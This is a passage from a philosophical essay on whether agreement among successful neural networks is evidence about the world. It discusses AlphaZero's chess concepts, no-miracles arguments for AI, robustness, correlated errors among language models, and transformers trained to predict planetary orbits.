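In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested whether the network had developed concepts that human players use. For each concept, such as king safety or threats against a player's pieces, they trained linear models to predict its value from the network's activity at every layer and at many points in training. Many of the concepts became predictable from this activity as AlphaZero improved. The values it gave the pieces also came close to the traditional ones, in which a knight is worth about three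 pawns and a queen about nine.

AlphaZero saw no human games, so shared human data can't explain this agreement. The shared task still can, because AlphaZero and human players follow the same rules and both try to win. Even when researchers can read a concept from a network, the network may not use it to choose moves. The researchers also could not find concepts that people lack, because they began with a list of human ones.

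Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), went looking for those. They took positions where AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and treated a concept as a direction *v* in the network's activity that separates the two. In simplified form, they looked for the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that

*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

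for every pair, where *z*⁺ is the network's activity for a position in the preferred line and *z*⁻ its activity for the corresponding position in the rejected one.

They then filtered the results. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it and checking whether the student chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They tested whether a concept was new by checking whether directions drawn from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it more accurately than directions drawn from human games.

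Four top grandmasters then worked through positions that illustrate the remaining concepts. They first chose moves without help, then studied AlphaZero's choices, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero, which never learned from people, relies less than human players do on the usual principles about which considerations matter most.

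The study had only four participants and no control group, so the players may have improved through practice or by getting better at guessing what AlphaZero would do. They also didn't have to put the concepts into words, so they may have learned something narrower than the network's version. Still, the result suggests that step 3 leaves out a category of concepts, those that people don't already share with a network but can at least partly learn from examples. People and AlphaZero reached the concept of king safety separately, but even the best players had apparently missed the new concepts until they were shown examples.

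There may also be concepts that are neither shared nor learnable. The study could not show how common these are, because its first filter removed any concept that the team failed to teach to a second network. That network had the same design as the first, so a concept it could not learn would probably be at least as hard for a person to learn.

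## Is agreement between successful models evidence of truth?

Step 4 of the argument from convergence is the inference that, if networks converge and people share part of what they converge on, the shared representation is evidence of how the world is. Both the networks' success at their tasks and their agreement might support this inference. Philosophers have recently examined success by extending the no-miracles argument from scientific theories to AI. The value of agreement depends on whether several imperfect models that give the same answer are better evidence than one, which is an older question about models in biology and climate science.

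### A no-miracles argument for AI

AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. In a 2020 competition, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up. A program that systematically misrepresented proteins would hardly predict their shapes this accurately.

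In 2024, the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel turned this thought into an argument about probabilities, which Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, restate in order to criticize it. Let *S* mean that a model is successful, *R* that it accurately represents what it predicts, and *F* the share of similar models that succeed. The argument is:

1. *P*(*S* | *R*, *F*) is high.
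2. *P*(*S* | not *R*, *F*) is low.
3. Therefore, *P*(*R* | *S*, *F*) is high.

The argument is about accuracy rather than truth because a network doesn't contain sentences that could be true or false. A map, likewise, can be accurate without being true or false.

*F* is meant to address an objection to the classical argument. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, compares that argument to a common mistake about medical tests. If a disease is rare, most people who test positive may be healthy, even if the test is good. Similarly, if accurate theories are rare, most successful theories may be inaccurate. Sprenger supposes that theories that are right about everything observable always succeed, and that other theories succeed a quarter of the time. Success then makes a theory more likely right than wrong only if its prior probability was above one fifth. (Sprenger prints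 one third, but his inequality gives one fifth.) If the prior probability was 0.05, wrong theories would have to succeed no more than about one time in twenty for the same result, which a skeptic has no reason to grant.

The share of successful models is supposed to supply the missing starting probability. If accurate models succeed with probability *s* and inaccurate ones with probability *s*′, and a share *r* of all models succeed, then the share of accurate models is

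*b* = (*r* − *s*′) / (*s* − *s*′)

Suppose half of all models succeed, and accurate ones succeed 90 percent of the time. If inaccurate models succeed 10 percent of the time, half of all models are accurate, and a successful model is accurate with probability 0.9. If inaccurate models succeed 40 percent of the time, only a fifth of all models are accurate, and the probability falls to 0.36. The overall success rate is the same in both cases, so we can't infer from it how likely a successful model is to be accurate without some idea of how often inaccurate models succeed.

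Successful networks may often agree without representing their targets accurately if Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, and Duede are right that networks are highly idealized models. *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism* suggests that the spread of programs that only extract correlations might bring about "the triumph of anti-realism over realism".

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, now prefer a weaker conclusion. They argue that success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were also *about* something. In their example, the accuracy of GraphCast, a global weather forecasting system, would be evidence that something inside it corresponds to the weather, whether or not that state is about the weather. This avoids the disjunction problem, which concerns what a state is about.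 But they point out that the new conclusion is also compatible with anti-realism, so it is easier to defend but gives less support to step 4.

### Is success only a good fit?

Pizzochero and Ratti object that networks mostly have the wrong kind of success. Philosophers of science distinguish prediction from accommodation. A theory accommodates a fact if its authors built it to fit that fact, and predicts the fact if it fits without their having done so. General relativity earned more credit for predicting how the Sun bends starlight than it would have if Einstein had adjusted it to give the right answer.

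Engineers call any output a prediction, and they usually test networks on inputs that were not in the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti don't think a new input is enough to make a correct answer a prediction rather than an accommodation. They argue that training selects a network to fit patterns, not individual inputs, so a correct answer is still an accommodation if the new input contains only patterns that were in the training data.

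To illustrate this, they trained a classifier to recognize breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using up to 32,000 small images of tissue from one Dutch hospital. They measured how often it gave a cancerous image a higher probability of cancer than a healthy one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently.

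They then calculated a "prediction score" for each image from the second hospital:

score = (average distance to the *k* nearest training images) / √2

The distances are between the vectors in the network's last layer before its answer, scaled to length 1. A score of 0 with *k* = 1 means that the network represents the new image exactly as it does some training image, and 1 is the largest possible score. With *k* = 10, the median was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. No correctly classified image scored above 0.36. Among correctly classified images, the network was also less confident about those with higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.85, with *k* = 100).

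A larger model gave similar results. ESM-2, a protein model from Meta with 650 million parameters, learned from protein sequences recorded by 2021. Pizzochero and Ratti took 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, hid 15 percent of the amino acids in each, and had the model fill them in. It filled in 5,583 correctly. With *k* = 10, the median score for these was 0.17 and the highest was 0.43. The full training set was too large to use, so they compared the proteins with 10,000 older sequences. Adding more sequences could only lower the scores. They note that most new database entries are relatives of old ones.

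They conclude that defenders of the no-miracles argument face a dilemma. If only pure predictions count as success, networks almost never succeed, and the first premise fails. If accommodations count too, training explains the success, and there is no miracle left to explain.

The prediction score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it measures distance in the network's own representation. Suppose the network has learned to recognize cancer and ignore staining. It will then place a cancerous image from the second hospital near cancerous images from the first, and the score will be low, as a realist would expect. Correct answers did have nearly the same median scores at both hospitals, even though the slides look different. But this could be because the new images contained little that was new to the network, or because the network had learned to disregard what was new, and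 the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Realists also have a general reply to explanations by selection. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin compared successful theories to Wimbledon finalists. The qualifying rounds explain why the final features great players, but not why these particular players are great. Likewise, training explains how engineers came to have AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein shapes. But an exact copy that appeared by accident would predict them just as well, so something about the program itself must explain its success.

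This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that the network succeeds because it represents the target accurately. A network that relied on the first hospital's staining would also succeed there because of something about the network. To rule this out, researchers have to test the network under different conditions. A classifier that depended entirely on the first hospital's methods would have failed at the second. Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success under changed conditions is evidence that a model has captured the pattern of interest.

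Their disagreement with realists is therefore narrower than the dilemma suggests. Step 4 needs evidence that a network has captured more than the peculiarities of its training data, and it doesn't matter much whether that evidence counts as a prediction. But testing a network under new conditions can only rule out dependence on the conditions that changed. Both hospitals used the same two dyes, and pathologists labelled the slides from both, so the test can rule out dependence on one hospital's habits but not on habits that all pathologists share.

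Pizzochero and Ratti add that general relativity rested partly on principles that did not come from the data it explained, whereas the constraints on a learning system are generic. AlphaFold2 is at least a partial exception. Its designers built in geometric constraints that every physically possible structure must satisfy and used the fact that evolutionarily related proteins fold in similar ways, so some of its success may come from what biologists already knew.

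### What agreement could add

Successful models sometimes contradict one another. Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, gives an example from nuclear physics. Some models of the nucleus assume that its particles interact strongly, while others assume that they hardly interact at all, and both kinds make good predictions. If five successful models contradict one another, at most one can be true, so their probabilities of being true can't average more than 0.2. Boge uses such conflicts to argue against inferring from a field's success rate that a theory in that field is probably true.

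Networks that agree would at least avoid this problem. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that agreement between models can also be a reason to trust a result. Every model of a living population leaves things out or gets them wrong. But if several models simplify in different ways and still give the same result, he argued, the result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He used three models to support the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broad range of conditions.

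The philosopher William Wimsatt extended this idea, known as robustness, to measurement and perception. We trust that a table is there partly because we can both see and touch it, and the two senses are unlikely to fail in the same way. The best-known scientific case is probably Jean Perrin's early twentieth-century argument for atoms. He compared about a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, including the jiggling of tiny particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates roughly agreed, which would have been a remarkable coincidence if molecules did not exist.

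Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that if we know one of a set of models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if they may all be false, their agreement might come from a shared assumption. Wendy Parker reached a similar conclusion in 2011 about climate models, which share gaps in scientific knowledge, simplifications and sometimes computer code. Parker found that their agreement on a prediction did not by itself show that the prediction was likely to be true, or justify much more confidence in it. Parker was not arguing that the predictions were wrong, and climate scientists have other evidence for many of them.

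Neural networks seem closer to climate models than to Perrin's experiments, since many share data, designs and training methods. The same problem affects agreement over time. In a fuller version of his model, Sprenger counts a theory's long stability as evidence for it, because scientists would probably have replaced a theory that had many good rivals. A realist could treat agreement between older and newer networks as this kind of stability. But a laboratory that reuses last year's data and design will often reproduce last year's representation, even if good alternatives exist.

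### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose one network has a certain structure in its representation, such as a particular grouping of animals. Let *H* be the claim that this structure is real, and suppose we start out undecided, with *P*(*H*) = 0.5. If the structure is real, a second network has a 0.9 chance of learning it too. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(*H* | agreement) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + *q* × 0.5) = 0.9 / (0.9 + *q*)

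where *q* is the probability that the second network agrees even though the structure is not real. If the networks have little in common, *q* might be 0.1, and agreement raises our confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. If they learned from the same biased photographs, *q* might be 0.6, and agreement raises it only to 0.6. The networks agree equally well in both cases.

More networks help a great deal if their mistakes are independent. If the structure is not real, the chance that two further networks both agree with the first is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance for three is 0.001. Shared causes prevent the probability from shrinking like this. Suppose that, if the structure is not real, there is a 5/9 chance that something in the common data makes every network learn it anyway. Otherwise, each network agrees by accident with probability 0.1. The chance that *n* further networks all agree is then

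5/9 + (4/9) × 0.1ⁿ

which is 0.6 for one network and never falls below 0.55. To be generous to the realist, suppose also that if the structure is real, the chance that all the further networks agree stays at 0.9 however many there are.

| Further networks that agree | Confidence if mistakes are independent | Confidence if causes are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.616 |
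| 3 | 0.999 | 0.618 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.618 |

After the first network, nine more with the same causes add less than 0.02 to our confidence that the structure is real. Agreement from a network trained on entirely different data would add far more. If that network had a 0.9 probability of agreeing when the structure is real and 0.1 when it is not, its agreement would raise our confidence from 0.618 to about 0.94.

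These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true value of *q* for the networks in published comparisons. But they illustrate why the number of agreeing models is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. A hundred language models trained on much the same web pages may provide little more evidence than two. Agreement is stronger evidence when it is between models of molecules that take different kinds of input, or between a chess program and people whose games it wasn't trained on, although even these systems are not fully independent.

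### Language models that make the same mistakes

Checking whether models make the same mistakes is one way to estimate how independent they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

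| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. On HELM, their statistical model implies about 60 percent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

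Here the better models agreed more on false answers. This is a difficulty for the argument from convergence, which treats growing agreement among better models as a sign that they are approaching the truth. Usama and Chang's finding that models were more alike on problems most of them failed raises the same difficulty.

Kim and colleagues also show that using agreement as a substitute for truth can distort evaluations. Developers often have one language model grade another. In their study, such a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect tended to be larger for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated more accurate models because it could not recognize right answers to questions it got wrong.

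A realist has several replies. Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because people who write tests try to make some wrong answers tempting. Two students who had never met would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. The questions that two very good models both fail are also unusual. Some may be badly worded, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. That could explain part of the rise with accuracy. Finally, the study compares answers, and two networks can give the same answer without having similar representations.

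Agreement between models can be evidence of truth even when their errors are correlated. Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, an answer they both gave would be right 94 percent of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 20 percent of the questions and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases. Both are then right on 60 percent of all questions and share a wrong answer on 12 percent, so an answer they agree on is right 83 percent of the time. That is less than 94 percent but more than the 70 percent for either model alone.

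This reply works for test questions because researchers can use an answer key to check how often the models are right, but no such key exists for the structure of a representation.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In physics, researchers can come closer to having a known truth to compare a model against. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the early seventeenth century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits has learned Newton's law.

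They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. The team then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

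*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. If the network already used something like this law to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples. When the team gave it 1 percent of the true forces in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor.

The team also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

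*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁))

which does not even include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks, not on one general law.

Networks of different designs can also agree on something other than the full state of the world. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network, including transformers and older designs, to predict moves in the board game Othello. They then trained the networks on small, made-up tasks that depended on the position of the pieces. All five tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. One network, trained to reconstruct the board, often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves. This fits the shared-tasks explanation well, since the networks had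 only needed to know which moves could come next. A realist could answer that the set of legal moves is also a real feature of the game, but the networks' common representation would still not be a complete picture of the board.

The realist's best reply to the orbit experiment is that the network's design was at fault. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own vector, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn from scratch which bins are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it could not work out the distances it needed to calculate the force.

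Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on ordinary coordinates, and added a little noise to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many earlier positions the network could use, and tested how well a linear model could predict certain quantities from the network's internal activity. They scored this with *R*², which is 1 when the predictions are perfect.

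| Positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Last 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network represented Newton's force almost perfectly when given two positions, but when given a hundred it represented the ellipse, as Kepler would have. So a general-purpose network can learn to represent the force without having the law of gravity built in. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a similar result in which transformers trained on oscillating systems computed the matrix exponential, a method physicists use for the same problem. An earlier network also recovered Newton's law of gravity, but its designers had built in his laws of motion.

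This reply shows that the failure Vafa and colleagues found is not inevitable. However, the researchers chose the limit of two positions because they already knew that Newton's mechanics needs only two. They also knew which quantities to look for, and a network may not use a quantity that a linear model can read from it.

The more serious problem for step 4 is that the networks with longer histories predicted orbits better. The Keplerian method is less sensitive to noise because it fits a curve to many points instead of relying on the last two. If laboratories kept whichever designs predicted best, their networks would probably converge on ellipses. The networks would agree more as their predictions improved, but none would precisely represent the force that produces the orbits.

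This need not trouble a convergent realist. Planets do move approximately in ellipses, and Newton's theory preserves that result, so the networks would have agreed on something true. But they would have agreed only on the shape of the orbits, not on its cause, which is about as much as a structural realist would claim.

Changed conditions could reveal the difference, as they did for the tissue classifier. Suppose a collision knocks a planet into a new orbit. A network that uses only the last two positions could follow the new path almost at once, while one that fits an ellipse to the last hundred positions would keep relying on points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that represent forces will cope better with unfamiliar situations in general.
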